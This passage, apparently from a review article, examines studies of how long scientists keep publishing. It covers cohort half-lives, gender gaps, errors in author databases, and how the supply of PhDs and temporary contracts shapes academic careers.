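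The number of new doctorates grew over the longer period that Waaijer and colleagues studied. A stable share of a growing group should produce more long careers, but the number in INSPEC stayed flat. The two studies cover different fields and countries, which may explain the difference. Each later INSPEC cohort also had less time to qualify, which may have hidden an increase.

Mathematics fits this explanation less well. Mihaljević-Brandt, Santamaría and Tullney (2016), in *The Effect of Gender in the Publication Patterns in Mathematics*, used zbMATH, a database of mathematical publications, to follow authors with at least one article in a core mathematics journal. Among those who had published for at least five years, the percentage who stopped during the next five years rose across cohorts from 1970 onwards, for both men and women. Undergraduates and technicians with a single paper cannot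 account for this rise, because the calculation excludes them.

Mihaljević-Brandt and colleagues attribute the rise to a shortage of permanent posts, but they had no employment records. If mathematicians also began to publish earlier in their training, people five years past their first paper would have been less established in the 1990s than in the 1970s, and more would have left for that reason alone. As in INSPEC, the number of people with long careers did not fall as the rate of departure rose. The number who lasted at least ten years grew from about 1,500 per cohort in the 1970s to about 1,800 in the 1990s.

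## 2018: The finding that half of a cohort now leaves within five years

The best-known claim about short scientific careers comes from *Changing demographics of scientific careers*, published in December 2018 by Staša Milojević and Filippo Radicchi of Indiana University and John Walsh of Georgia Tech. They reported that the time it took for half of a cohort to leave its field fell from 35 years in the 1960s to five years in the 2010s. Over the same period, the share of scientists who never led a paper rose from 25% to 60%.

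Milojević and colleagues left people with a single paper out of their survival curves. Their half-life of 35 years can therefore be right even though Price and Gürsey found that more than half of new authors in the 1960s never appeared in a second year.

### Three fields and their main journals

The data came from Web of Science and covered 71,164 scientists in astronomy, 20,704 in ecology and 17,646 in robotics, according to Georgia Tech's *Study Finds Dramatic Growth in Numbers of “Supporting Scientists” on Research Teams*. Astronomers made up 65% of the total, so any figure that pools the three fields mostly describes astronomy. The records for astronomy and ecology began in 1961. Milojević and colleagues started the robotics records in 1985 because none of the field's core journals existed before 1983, so the comparison with the 1960s covers only astronomy and ecology.

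Scientists counted as entering a field when they published their first paper in its principal journals, so a laser physicist with ten years of publications who then wrote for an astronomy journal would count as a new astronomer. Taylor reports that the rule for exit was based on a three-year period, shorter than the five years that Waaijer and colleagues allowed.

Milojević and colleagues also sorted authors by how long they lasted. Shane Hanlon, who managed a science communication programme at the American Geophysical Union (AGU), lists the five categories in AGU's *Scientists who leave academia aren’t dropouts. They’re scientists* (2018):

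| Category | Publishing record |
|---|---|
| Transient | One paper |
| Junior dropout | Left less than 10 years after the first paper |
| Early-career dropout | Left after 11–15 years |
| Mid-career dropout | Left after 16–20 years |
| Full-career scientist | Continued for more than 20 years |

This study uses "transient" slightly differently from Price and Gürsey, who counted years. Someone who wrote three papers in 1967 and none afterwards was a transient in their study but would be a junior dropout in this one.

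### What happened to the people with one paper

Transients made up roughly a quarter of each cohort in astronomy and 50% to 70% in ecology and robotics, according to passages of the study quoted in IPBiz's blog post *PNAS paper on the rise of the temporary workforce in science* (2018). These shares were fairly constant in most cohorts but began to rise in about the 1990s, especially in ecology and robotics.

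In Price and Gürsey's 1960s sample, 56% to 67% of newcomers were transients, and this is the right figure to compare with a cohort. Ecology and robotics are close to it, while astronomy has unusually few transients. Milojević and colleagues considered astronomy similar to the 1960s sample, but they were comparing it with the 25% of all authors publishing in a year who were transients.

The survival curves cover only authors who continued after their first paper. In an ecology cohort of 100 with 60 transients, more than half have left after one paper, however long the other 40 stay. With transients included, the half-life of the whole cohort would be close to zero in both the 1960s and the 2010s.

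Astronomy would still show a large fall. Suppose 25 of 100 newcomers write only one paper and the other 75 leave at a steady rate. The cohort will have halved when 25 of those 75 have left. If the half-life of the 75 fell from 35 years to five, the whole cohort's half-life would fall from about 20 years to about three.

So the headline result is about people who publish at least twice. Among them, later cohorts left much sooner.

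### Sixty per cent who never led a paper

The share of supporting authors rose from 25% to 60%. Many of them may have written only one paper, although the term "supporting author" suggests technicians and staff researchers who spend decades helping others with their papers.

About a quarter of recent transients led their single paper, compared with half in the 1960s. Suppose that supporting authors make up 60% of a whole cohort, transients included. In a recent ecology cohort of 100 people with 60 transients, 45 of the transients would never have led a paper, and they would be three quarters of the 60 supporting authors. In an astronomy cohort of 100 with 25 transients, about 19 would never have led, so the other 41 supporting authors would be people who published again. The share of lead authors was similar in all three fields, so the same 60% could be mostly people who had brief contact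 with research in ecology and mostly people with longer supporting careers in astronomy.

People in supporting jobs may leave early because universities offer them no way to advance, but leaving early can also make someone a supporting author. A student who leaves after two papers as a coauthor has had little chance to lead a third. In new cohorts, some people are also counted as supporting authors only because they will lead their first paper after the data end.

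### A yearly risk of leaving

Until the 1980s, or the 1990s in astronomy, more than half of each cohort went on to a full career of at least 20 years. Later cohorts left faster in all three fields, though at different rates.

Milojević and colleagues could reproduce this attrition with a "relatively simple" formula for the hazard. If the hazard h were the same every year, the share still publishing after t years would be:

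S(t) = (1 − h)^t

If the chance of leaving is the same every year, a half-life of 35 years means that about 2% of the remaining cohort leaves each year, and a half-life of five years means that about 13% does. At those rates, 67% and 6% of the cohort, respectively, would reach 20 years. These figures are a rough guide to the size of the change. If the chance of leaving fell over a career, as Price and Gürsey believed, more than 6% would reach 20 years with a five-year half-life.

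Milojević took the results as evidence against the usual picture of a leaky pipeline, in which scientists leave at a few critical stages. "The pipe is leaking throughout," she says in Times Higher Education's *Half of US scientists drop out of academia within five years* (2018). Steady losses from a cohort are weak evidence that scientists leave at every stage. Some people publish first as undergraduates and others near the end of a doctorate, so even if everyone left when they graduated, their departures would fall in different years after the first paper.

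### Early papers say little about who will stay

In the hazard model, authors who published more at the start of their careers tended to last longer, and the trend was statistically significant. But early productivity, citations to early work, and the amount of early collaboration all failed to predict reliably who would stay.

In a large sample, a trend can be beyond reasonable doubt and still be of little use for judging individuals. Suppose 55% of 10,000 authors with many early papers have full careers, compared with 45% of 10,000 authors with few. Chance would almost never produce such a gap, but a committee that backed everyone with many early papers and nobody with few would be wrong about 45% of the 20,000 authors.

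Georgia Tech's release adds that the number of papers published in the first five years was linked to career length for lead authors, but nothing seemed to predict it for supporting authors. Someone who leaves in the second year cannot publish in the third, fourth or fifth, so a low count may be partly a result of leaving early. The calculation avoids this problem only if it excludes people who had left by year five.

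Sidelmann and Grimstrup (2025), in *Competition and survival in modern academia*, reduced the problem by using papers per year. In theoretical high-energy physics, they found that productivity and collaboration had become reliable predictors of survival as competition grew. However, they define survival as a career longer than 12 years, and their "early" rates cover everything up to year 12 or the person's exit, whichever comes first. These rates show how the records of people who stayed differed from those of people who left, but a funder choosing among third-year researchers would not have most of that information.

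### How much of the fall could come from the method

Sidelmann and Grimstrup criticise the 2018 study for relying on a fixed list of principal journals while the number of other journals grew. That growth could shorten measured careers even if scientists published for just as long as before. For example, an ecologist who writes one paper a year and publishes four in five of them in the principal journals has a less than 1% chance of going three years in a row without a paper in those journals. If new journals attract so many papers that only three in ten of hers go to the principal ones, the chance rises to about one in three, and a three-year rule is much more likely to count her as having left.

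Even the abstract's cautious wording, that people have "left the field", would be wrong about her. The size of the effect is hard to judge from the principal journals alone. The effect probably does not explain the whole decline, because Sidelmann and Grimstrup searched for their physicists' papers in all journals and still found a steep fall in survival.

Employment records also give a less bleak picture of astronomy. Perley (2019), in *Gender and the Career Outcomes of PhD Astronomers in the United States*, followed 1,063 people who received doctorates from 28 American programmes over 13 years. About 65% of the men and 66% of the women found long-term jobs in astronomy or closely related academic fields. Half of the 1,063 are very unlikely to have left research within five years of a first paper, since that would often mean leaving at about the time they finished their doctorates.

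The two studies count different people. The principal journals also list undergraduates, engineers and astronomers trained in other countries, while Perley's sample omits students who never finished their degrees. Perley also counts people who moved to a related field, who could appear as exits in the journal data. A doctoral student in astronomy wondering about the chances of an academic career would learn more from Perley's figure than from the five-year half-life.

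The disagreement with Waaijer and colleagues is also smaller than it looks. Their finding that long careers in astrophysics held steady covers only people who graduated by 1985, and Milojević and colleagues found that full careers remained common in astronomy until the 1990s.

Later cohorts are also the hardest to measure in the 2018 study. Someone who first published in 2010 reached the five-year mark in 2015, and a three-year absence after that could not be confirmed until 2018, the year the study appeared. A half-life of five years "in the 2010s" must therefore be based on people who started at the very beginning of the decade, unless it is partly a projection. The evidence that fewer people have full careers is more secure, because once half of a cohort has left for good after five or ten years, it is already certain that no more than half can last for 20.

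The first robotics cohorts probably included established engineers who had worked elsewhere before the field had its own journals. Most would already have passed the early years, when authors are most likely to leave, which would make those cohorts look more persistent than later cohorts of students. Some authors counted as new in astronomy and ecology in 1961 may also have been veterans. But people in mid-career would have retired well before another 35 years had passed, so they cannot account for the long half-life of the 1960s.

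A change in who becomes an author can lower a cohort's half-life, just as it can lower the share of long careers. Suppose that supporting authors have a half-life of three years and lead authors one of 35, and that the chance of leaving in any given year is constant within each group. If a quarter of the cohort are supporting authors, half of the cohort has left after about 21 years. If 60% are supporting authors, half has left after about six. The cohort's half-life falls by more than two thirds, even though neither group's prospects have changed. Separate survival curves for people who started in similar jobs would show whether their prospects had also worsened. Dividing authors by whether they ever led a paper is a poor substitute, because those who stay longer have more chances to lead.

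Milojević told Times Higher Education that the main patterns were consistent across the three fields, which suggested they applied widely. This consistency is some evidence for that, since the fields differ in size and in their share of transients. But all three analyses used the same database and approach, so an error caused by the growth of journals could affect all of them. Computer science is at least a partial exception, because Wu and colleagues found no lasting increase in early departures there.

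### "Temporary" scientists and "dropouts"

The study's title refers to "the rise of the temporary workforce". Hanlon, who had moved from research into policy and then science communication, objected to being classed with the dropouts. "I did not drop out of science," he wrote. He also questioned who decides that someone has left "prematurely", and why a "full" career should mean 20 years of papers. Several scientists who had built careers outside universities agreed with him in the comments. One ecologist had given up a tenure-track post that was mostly teaching and then spent 20 years doing research at a field station.

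Hanlon accepted the study's main findings, and some of the words he complained about, such as "survival", are standard statistical terms. His objection to "temporary" is stronger, because the word describes a job and the study measured publications. The study would count a laboratory technician with a permanent post and one paper in 30 years as a transient, and a researcher who publishes for 21 years on a series of one-year contracts as a full-career scientist.

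Walsh's own comments show that the word fits only loosely. In Georgia Tech's release, he says that large groups create specialists who become "permanent staff members" supporting the team. According to the same release, supporting scientists often move between temporary assignments. Both kinds surely exist, but author lists cannot show how many of each.

The study also could not determine where people went after they stopped publishing. Walsh mentioned teaching, research administration and industrial research as jobs that use the skills of a doctorate without requiring academic papers. However, Times Higher Education reported in its headline that half of US scientists leave academia, although the study's abstract doesn't mention a restriction to the United States or any record of employment.

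Milojević and colleagues called for a reform of university careers. They thought universities still treated research groups like families, in which professors train students to become professors. They argued that a better model would be a colony of social insects, where most members do specialised work and few reproduce. Milojević proposed fewer postdoctoral posts and more jobs for staff scientists, who would also receive a larger share of funders' grants.

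The case for those jobs depends partly on why people leave. If most supporting scientists want to stay but cannot find a post, permanent positions would keep their experience in the laboratory and spare many of them an unwanted career change. If most had always planned to work in industry, the positions would keep fewer of them. Milojević blamed a shortage of academic jobs and research money, which is plausible given the growth in doctorates, but the publication records do not show what the leavers wanted.

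## 2019 to 2026: Larger samples test whether careers are shortening

Milojević and Radicchi, two of the three scientists who reported the five-year half-life, later joined Boothby and colleagues to study a much larger sample of 3,525,183 researchers from Web of Science. They found that the mix of newcomers and veterans in the American scientific workforce hardly changed between 1990 and 2010. Two years after that study, Kwiek and Szymula compared scientists in 38 countries who first published in 2000 with those who started in 2010, and found that the later group left considerably sooner. Both results could be right, because they cover departures in different years.

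### A stable workforce in the United States

Boothby and colleagues counted people as American researchers if at least 85% of their papers listed an American institution. Each year, an average of 11% of this workforce published their last paper, and 1.26 people entered for each one who left.

With these figures, the growth formula from the first section, G = T × (R − 1), gives 0.11 × 0.26, or about 3% a year. Fields reach their growth rates in different ways:

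| Field | Turnover rate | Replacement rate | Growth from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 13% | 1.18 | 2.3% |
| Earth and space sciences | 7% | 1.48 | 3.4% |
| Health | 11% | 1.48 | 5.3% |

Half of all researchers had a career age of five years or less, and about 35% had a career age of ten or more. Over 20 years these shares changed so little that Boothby and colleagues could not tell whether the slight growth in the youngest groups was real. Health research became younger as it expanded, while physics grew slowly and aged until about 2000.

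If half-lives had collapsed throughout science, the age mix should have shifted a great deal. In a workforce that grows by 3% a year, where everyone has the same yearly risk of leaving, a half-life of 35 years would eventually result in about 61% of people having ten or more years in the field, or somewhat fewer after allowing for retirement, compared with only about 18% for a half-life of five years. The change would take a decade or two, because people who started under the old conditions stay on. Even so, 20 years of near stability is hard to reconcile with a collapse of that size across all fields.

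A workforce's age mix depends on arrivals as well as departures, so it can stay stable even if career lengths change. Turnover rose to a peak in 1997 and then fell until 2010, while the replacement rate went up. Fewer departures make a workforce older and more arrivals make it younger, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

The fall in turnover is therefore better evidence than the age mix. An American researcher was a little less likely to stop publishing in 2010 than one at the same career age in 1997. Unfinished histories cannot explain this, because they would make turnover look higher in 2010. Someone who stopped in 1997 had 22 years to reappear before the data end in 2019, but someone who stopped in 2010 had only nine, so the later departures probably include more researchers who had only paused. Better journal coverage may explain some of the fall, if the index included papers in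 2010 that it would have missed in 1997.

The number of people leaving science can grow even while each person's risk of leaving falls. Boothby and colleagues projected a workforce of 1,000 forward for 50 years, once with 1997 rates and once with 2010 rates. The 2010 rates led to fewer departures at first but more later, because the workforce had grown larger than under the 1997 rates.

These findings apply only to people with at least two papers. In the first section's example, turnover was just under 8%. Excluding the 40 authors who leave each year after a single paper lowers it to under 5% (60 of 1,280 people), while barely changing the size of the workforce. It would also hide any growth in the number of one-paper authors, such as the growth Milojević and colleagues found in ecology and robotics from about the 1990s.

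### Scientists who started in 2000 and in 2010

Kwiek and Szymula used Scopus to follow 142,776 scientists who first published in 2000 and 232,843 who first published in 2010. The scientists worked in 16 disciplines in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine, and each had at least two articles or conference papers. The table gives the share of each group still publishing.

| Years since first paper | Women, 2000 | Women, 2010 | Men, 2000 | Men, 2010 |
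|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.1% | 94.8% | 95.4% | 94.6% |
| 3 | 79.9% | 77.6% | 81.7% | 77.4% |
| 5 | 67.7% | 63.3% | 71.3% | 63.8% |
| 9 | 51.5% | 41.4% | 56.7% | 42.4% |

For men and women together, 30% of the 2000 cohort left within five years, 48% within ten and 68% within 19. In the 2010 cohort, 36% left within five years. The time it took half of a cohort to leave fell from about 11 years to about eight.

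Kwiek and Szymula agree with the 2018 study that later cohorts leave sooner, but they find a half-life of eight years for recent starters, compared with five in the 2018 study. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of journals, since Scopus covers all fields and the 2018 study used only each field's main journals.

The dates also help explain the results for the United States. The 2010 cohort's departures in the table all fall between 2011 and 2019, after the period that Boothby and colleagues analysed. If early careers became less secure after 2010, their data would not show it. The 38 countries also differ widely, so the United States may have followed a different course from the average. Among women who started in medicine in 2000, 42% were still publishing after ten years in Germany, compared with 69% in Poland and 72% in Portugal.

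### Unequal time to reappear

This comparison somewhat favored the 2000 cohort, whose members had more time to return after a gap in publishing. The data ran to 2022, and anyone whose last paper appeared in 2018 or earlier counted as having left. A member of the 2010 cohort who seemed to leave in year nine therefore had four years in which to publish again, while a member of the 2000 cohort who seemed to leave at the same career age had 14.

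The 2000 cohort shows roughly how much this matters. About 4.6% of its still-active members left each year in years 12 to 14, and the rate then climbed to 7.2% in year 19. Few people retire 19 years after their first paper, so most of this rise probably comes from people who were between papers when the data ended. The 2010 cohort went through the same calendar years at career ages five to nine. Subtracting this rise from its yearly exit rates raises its nine-year survival from 42% to about 45%, still well below the 2000 cohort's 55%. The right correction may be larger, since about 3% of the 2010 cohort typically published only every fourth year, compared with just over 1% of the 2000 cohort.

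The two-paper rule also favours people who started earlier. Someone who published one paper in 2000 and another in 2018 is in the sample as a long-lasting author, but someone who started in 2010 and will publish their second paper in 2028 is not in it.

Missing first names may cause a similar problem. Kwiek and Szymula needed first names to infer gender, so they dropped authors known only by their initials. They note that the share of papers with first names varies over time. If that share grew, a scientist who published in 2000 and 2001 and then stopped was more likely to be dropped than a colleague who was still publishing in 2015. The remaining sample would then contain too many long careers among scientists who started in 2000. The size of this effect is unclear.

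Still, the data's cutoff can't explain all of the difference, because some of it appears early in careers. By the end of the third year, 81% of the 2000 cohort and 77% of the 2010 cohort were still publishing, and everyone who had left by then had at least ten years to reappear in the data. Either scientists' prospects had worsened, or the mix of people starting to publish had changed.

### One thousand doctoral students

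In a hypothetical country with 1,000 doctoral students in each year group, 500 leave research at graduation. Of the 500 who stay, some leave each year, and 250 are still publishing 25 years later.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 students leave research when they graduate. If students publish their first papers only after graduating, the database records only the 500 who stay, and their careers have a half-life of 25 years. If every student instead starts publishing two years before graduation and writes two papers by then, the database records 1,000 new authors, half of whom stop publishing after two years.

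| Who publishes two papers before graduating | New authors counted | Cohort half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 500 | 25 years |
| Everyone who stays and half of those who leave | 750 | About 12 years |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 2 years |

In every row, 500 students leave at graduation and 250 are still publishing 25 years later. The only change to anyone's career is that students publish sooner.

The middle row shows that a two-paper minimum is only a partial safeguard. It excludes students who leave with one paper, but if later students write two before leaving, they are counted and the half-life drops. Something like this has probably happened in several fields, since Waaijer and colleagues found that researchers had shifted from publishing their first paper after the doctorate to publishing it before.

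Boothby and colleagues mention this shift toward earlier publishing and argue that their data's limitations, taken together, should lead them to underestimate how much careers have shortened. That is right for people who stay in research, because an earlier first paper makes their careers look longer. But the shift has the opposite effect for students who leave, because some who would once have been missing from the data now count as short-career authors.

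But earlier publishing probably does not explain the whole difference between the 2000 and 2010 cohorts. Students who leave at graduation should mostly be gone within about five years of their first paper. Of the people in the 2000 cohort who were publishing after five years, 78% were still publishing after nine, compared with 66% in the 2010 cohort, or about 70% after correcting for unfinished histories. By this stage, many would have been in postdoctoral posts or their first permanent jobs. The most likely explanation seems to be that their prospects worsened, although some late departures may be former students whose last thesis papers took years to appear.

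### Men and women

The table for the two cohorts also shows that the gap between men and women almost closed. In the 2000 cohort, women were about an eighth more likely than men to leave within five years. In the 2010 cohort, the difference was half a percentage point. The gap narrowed because five-year survival fell more for men (7.5 points) than for women (4.4 points).

Huang, Gates and colleagues (2019), in *Historical comparison of gender inequality in scientific careers across countries and disciplines*, found a gender gap that had widened over six decades. They studied 1,523,002 scientists in Web of Science whose publishing careers ended between 1955 and 2010. On average, men published for 11.0 years and women for 9.3. Each year, 9.0% of active men and 10.8% of active women stopped publishing, close to the turnover that Boothby and colleagues found in the United States. Women left at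 a higher rate throughout their careers, not just at the start.

The widening gap is consistent with the later convergence because Huang and colleagues sampled only careers that had ended by 2010, when Kwiek and Szymula's later cohort was just starting.

A new scientist also can't use the averages of 11.0 and 9.3 years to predict how long their career will last. The sample includes people who started in 2000 only if they left within about ten years. Growth in the number of new scientists lowers the average further. If half of every cohort published for two years and the other half for 30, the mean career would be 16 years. But if each cohort were also 3% larger than the one before, the mean among this year's leavers would be only about 10.5 years, because the short-career leavers would come from a recent cohort much larger than that of the long-career leavers. The sample also leaves out authors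 with one paper and anyone whose papers all fell within 365 days. Huang and colleagues also excluded researchers from China, Japan, South Korea and several other places, because programs have trouble telling apart many Asian names and inferring gender from them.

In some fields, women still leave at higher rates than men. In biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology, 37% of the women who started in 2000 left within five years, compared with 31% of the men. The gap was smaller for those who started in 2010. In physics and astronomy, the rates were nearly equal even for the 2000 cohort, at 28% for women and 29% for men.

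Psychology has changed less than the sciences as a whole. Zhao and colleagues followed 78,216 psychologists who began publishing between 2000 and 2014. After five years, 70% of women and 76% of men were still active, and after 15 years, 47% of women and 53% of men were. Losses were heaviest between the fourth and sixth years, when women's annual risk of leaving was about 1.5 percentage points higher than men's. The gap was about the same for people who started in 2000–2004, 2005–2009 and 2010–2014.

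Psychologists also seem to have longer careers than other scientists. Half of the women had stopped after about 13 years and half of the men after about 18, compared with 10 and 12 years for the scientists who started in 2000. The entry rules probably explain some of the difference. Zhao and colleagues required at least 60% of a person's articles in the first three years to be in psychology, which excludes many people who helped with a psychology paper before moving on to other work.

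Kwiek and Szymula (2026), in *Survivors in science*, returned to the people who started in 2000, this time including three social sciences, and found 41,424 who were still publishing in 2020–2023. Men in this group had published 23% more than women, but men and women had similar citation rates. The study concerns inequality among those who stayed, so it does not show whether careers have shortened.

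### How many author records are wrong

Errors in author records could distort any of these results. Much of the recent evidence on such errors concerns OpenAlex, a free database that inherited the records of Microsoft Academic Graph. Huang and colleagues repeated their analysis in two databases, including Microsoft Academic Graph.

OpenAlex sometimes splits one author across several profiles and sometimes merges several authors into one. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, found the economist Claudia Goldin's papers split across three profiles. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites a profile under the name Xiaohong Chen with 19,030 publications, which is surely the work of many people. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (2025) tested OpenAlex against a checked set of papers and found 87 scholars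 with more than one OpenAlex identifier and 72 with none.

To see how common such errors are, Porter (2026), in *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, compared OpenAlex with the publication lists of 30 institutions, nearly all in English-speaking countries. The institutions had confirmed 50.4% of the papers that OpenAlex attributed to their researchers, and 69.6% of those attributed by Dimensions, a rival database. An unconfirmed paper may be correctly attributed but not yet recorded by the institution. Porter works for Digital Science, the company that makes Dimensions, so an independent check of the comparison would be useful.

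Porter's figure for splitting is more useful for studying careers. It comes from ORCID, a registry where researchers list their own papers. Of 168,960 ORCID records that matched Dimensions exactly, 4.0% were spread over more than one OpenAlex identifier. If 40 people in every 1,000 have one stray paper under a second identifier, the database lists 1,040 authors, and 40 of those entries, just under 4%, are false one-paper careers. That is far too few to explain why half or more of new authors appear only once. But people with an ORCID record are the easiest to identify, so the rate for everyone else is probably higher.

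*Evaluating authorship disambiguation quality through anomaly analysis on researchers' career transition* suggests that the share of wrong records could be much higher. Among biomedical researchers who had ever been last author, 62% held that position in the year of their first paper. Split records would produce this pattern, because a professor's paper that ends up in its own record looks like the work of a newcomer who starts as head of a laboratory and never publishes again. The rate was about 40% for people with an ORCID identifier and over 70% for those without. Some of the 62% must be genuine, because not every team puts its senior member last, and people who register with ORCID may also have different careers from those who don't. The test therefore shows where records are worse but doesn't measure how many are wrong.

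Because this pattern was about equally common in every cohort, splitting probably does not create a trend towards shorter careers.

Merging different scientists' records is more likely to create a false difference between cohorts. Someone who started in 2000 counts as still publishing after nine years if their record includes a paper from 2009 or later. In data that end in 2022, a stranger's paper from any of 14 years could wrongly meet that test. For someone who started in 2010, only a paper from 2019 to 2022 could. Merged records therefore make the earlier cohort look more persistent, which would exaggerate the difference that Kwiek and Szymula found.

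None of this measures the errors in Scopus or Web of Science, on which most of the career studies rely. Zhao and colleagues did clean their Scopus records by merging duplicate profiles and removing doubtful ones, which eliminated 3,574 of 91,774 profiles, or about 4%. That is reassuring for psychology, but the sample included only people with at least two papers, which had already excluded single-paper profiles, the ones most likely to be fragments.

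### Where short careers have become more common

The studies differ in whom they count and how, and this explains many of their disagreements.

| Study | Population | Measure | Period | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fronczak and colleagues | Physics, electrical engineering and computing | Share with papers at least 17 years apart | Started 1975–1987 | Fell, partly because the data end in 2004 |
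| Wu and colleagues | Computer science | Share who leave after the first year | Active 1960–2009 | Little change |
| Waaijer and colleagues | Published holders of American doctorates in five fields | Years from doctorate to last paper | Doctorates 1951–2010 | Long careers stable or more common; short ones slightly more common except in economics |
| Mihaljević-Brandt and colleagues | Mathematicians who had published for five years | Share who stop in the next five | Started 1970s–1990s | Rose |
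| Milojević and colleagues | Astronomy, ecology and robotics, at least two papers | Half-life in the main journals | 1960s–2010s | Half-life fell from 35 years to five |
| Boothby and colleagues | United States, all fields, at least two papers | Share who leave each year | 1990–2010 | Rose until 1997, then fell |
| Kwiek and Szymula | 38 countries, science and medicine, at least two papers | Share still publishing at each career age | Started 2000 and 2010 | Half-life fell from about 11 years to eight |
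| Huang and colleagues | Most countries outside East Asia, at least two papers | Time from first to last paper | Ended 1955–2010 | Gap between men and women widened |
| Zhao and colleagues | Psychology, at least two papers | Share still publishing at each career age | Started 2000–2014 | Early gap between men and women persisted |

The evidence that careers are shortening is strongest for people who publish more than once. The claim holds for mathematicians who started between the 1970s and the 1990s, for authors in the main journals of astronomy, ecology and robotics, and for scientists across the 38 countries when those who started in 2010 are compared with those who started in 2000. The true fall across the 38 countries is probably smaller than the published figure. The claim does not hold for the United States between 1997 and 2010, or for computer science before 2010.

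There is much less evidence that one-off authors have become more common. They were already the majority of newcomers in the 1960s, and in computer science their share hardly changed. Ecology and robotics are the main exceptions. Most of the large recent studies cannot show whether one-off authors have become more common, because they exclude people with a single paper.

The evidence on people with doctorates, the group that most worries universities and funders, is reassuring only for those who graduated by 1985, because Waaijer and colleagues could not follow later graduates for long enough. A study that followed people who earned doctorates in the 1990s and 2000s for at least 20 years after the degree would show whether the losses among recent authors also occurred among those who trained for research careers.

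## Why short careers are common, and where the leavers go

Author records show when people stop publishing but not why. Part of the reason is that universities train far more researchers than they employ permanently. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* (Roy, Velasco and Edwards, 2024) reports that over about five decades, American universities nearly doubled the number of doctorates they awarded in science and engineering, while the full-time share of faculty posts fell.

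### Eight doctorates for each professor

Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, measured this imbalance with a number from epidemiology. The basic reproductive number of a disease, R₀, is the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. In a university, it is the number of doctoral students one professor sees through to graduation over a whole career:

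R₀ = (doctorates awarded in a year ÷ number of professors) × years in a professor's career

"Professors" here means people who have tenure or hold posts that can lead to it. Suppose an engineering school has 50 professors who each stay for 20 years, and 20 students receive doctorates every year. Each professor then produces 0.4 graduates a year on average, or eight over a career (R₀ = 8). If the number of professors is fixed, only one of the eight can take over the post, so a graduate's chance of a professorship is 1/R₀, or 12.5%.

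Larson and colleagues estimated that an American engineering professor trains an average of 7.8 new PhDs over a career (R₀ = 7.8), which implies that a graduate has a 12.8% chance of getting an academic post. *A Note on PhD Population Growth in Biomedical Sciences* (Ghaffarzadegan, Hawley and colleagues, 2014) reports about one tenure-track post for every 6.3 graduates in biomedicine.

These odds depend on how long professors stay and whether universities add posts. *Late retirement, early careers* (Ghaffarzadegan and Xu, 2018) models openings as the sum of posts that professors vacate and posts that universities create. In the example, 2.5 professors leave each year. If the school grows by 3% a year, it adds another 1.5 posts annually, and the chance rises to 20%. If it doesn't grow and professors stay for 30 years instead of 20, fewer than two posts open each year, and the chance drops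 to about 8%. American professors have been retiring later since 1994, when universities lost the right to make them retire at 70.

Roy and colleagues repeated the calculation for engineering from 2006 to 2021, assuming 20-year careers. The chance of a tenure-track post fell from 18.5% in 2006 to 10.9% in 2014, then stayed between 11.3% and 12%. Many people who first published in 2010 would have been looking for permanent posts after 2014, when the odds were near their lowest. This fits the faster departures that Kwiek and Szymula found among scientists who started in 2010. However, engineering in one country can explain only a little of a pattern found across 38 countries.

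The figures for single disciplines are less reliable. R₀ was 17.3 in environmental engineering but 3.7 in departments that reported civil and environmental engineering together. Universities can choose between these categories. When Roy and colleagues combined both with civil engineering, R₀ was 6.3.

R₀ also doesn't measure when the other graduates stop publishing. One may leave research at graduation, while another may become a staff scientist and publish for 30 years.

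### Laboratories that run on temporary staff

Professors train so many students partly because students and postdocs do much of the research. Kuhnt, Müßig and Reitz (2024) report in *There are alternatives* that German universities employed 25,645 professors and about 190,000 other academic staff in 2021. They estimate that about 122,000 of these other staff, nearly five for each professor, did not yet have a doctorate. About 82% of the staff below professor had fixed-term contracts, and the average contract lasted 20 months.

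German law generally allows six years of temporary employment before the doctorate and six after it, but posts funded by project grants are exempt. Universities had about 77,000 such posts in 2021 and had made only 1,365 of them permanent.

Kuhnt and colleagues scaled the national figures down to an institute with six professors. A professorship there falls vacant about every four years, and another permanent research post about every three and a half. They assumed that temporary postdocs stay for six years. Over 12 years, about 17 postdocs would finish their six years, while only six or seven permanent posts would open.

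Kuhnt and colleagues calculate that German universities could create many more permanent posts on their existing budgets and still have room for new people. Universities often defend temporary contracts by saying that permanent staff would cost too much and block newcomers. If the calculation is right, the number of temporary posts is due partly to how universities choose to organise their staff, and not only to a lack of money.

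Researchers on short contracts can still have long careers. *The career paths of researchers in long-term employment on short-term contracts*, a case study of a British university, describes people who moved from one contract to the next for years. Some wrote grant proposals but could not officially lead the projects, because many funders require project leaders to have permanent posts.

### Survival in large and small groups

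The size of a student's research group is also related to whether the student stays. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022) combined publication data with the Academic Family Tree, a website where volunteers record who trained whom, to study 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. It defined a person's group as everyone who graduated under the same mentor within five years of that person, and compared the largest quarter of groups in each year with the smallest.

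Xing and colleagues counted people as survivors if they trained at least one person within 25 years of graduating. Among those who graduated in the 1990s, the survival rate was 30% to 40% lower for people from large groups. But the survivors from large groups trained more people and received more citations than survivors from small ones.

Overall survival fell from the 1970s onwards in all three fields. This is partly because survival is defined as becoming a mentor. If each mentor trains eight people and the number of mentors stays the same, only one in eight trainees can become a mentor. Groups generally grew over the period, so survival would have fallen even if every student had received as much attention as before.

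The difference between large and small groups needs another explanation. Xing and colleagues suggest that students in large groups compete for their mentor's time. Gaps in the family tree could also produce some of the difference, because students who left are less likely to add themselves. If a professor enters only her own students and her former supervisor, the supervisor's group looks small, and its one recorded member is someone who stayed in academia.

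The later success of people from large groups does not show that they were better trained either. If large groups lose more of their weaker students, those who remain will have better records on average, even if large and small groups teach equally well.

### Who designs the study and who runs the experiments

Larger teams can divide the work more finely. *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* sorts the tasks that 89,575 scientists reported doing on their papers into three groups: leading the research, supporting it directly by collecting and analysing data, and supporting it indirectly, for example by commenting on drafts.

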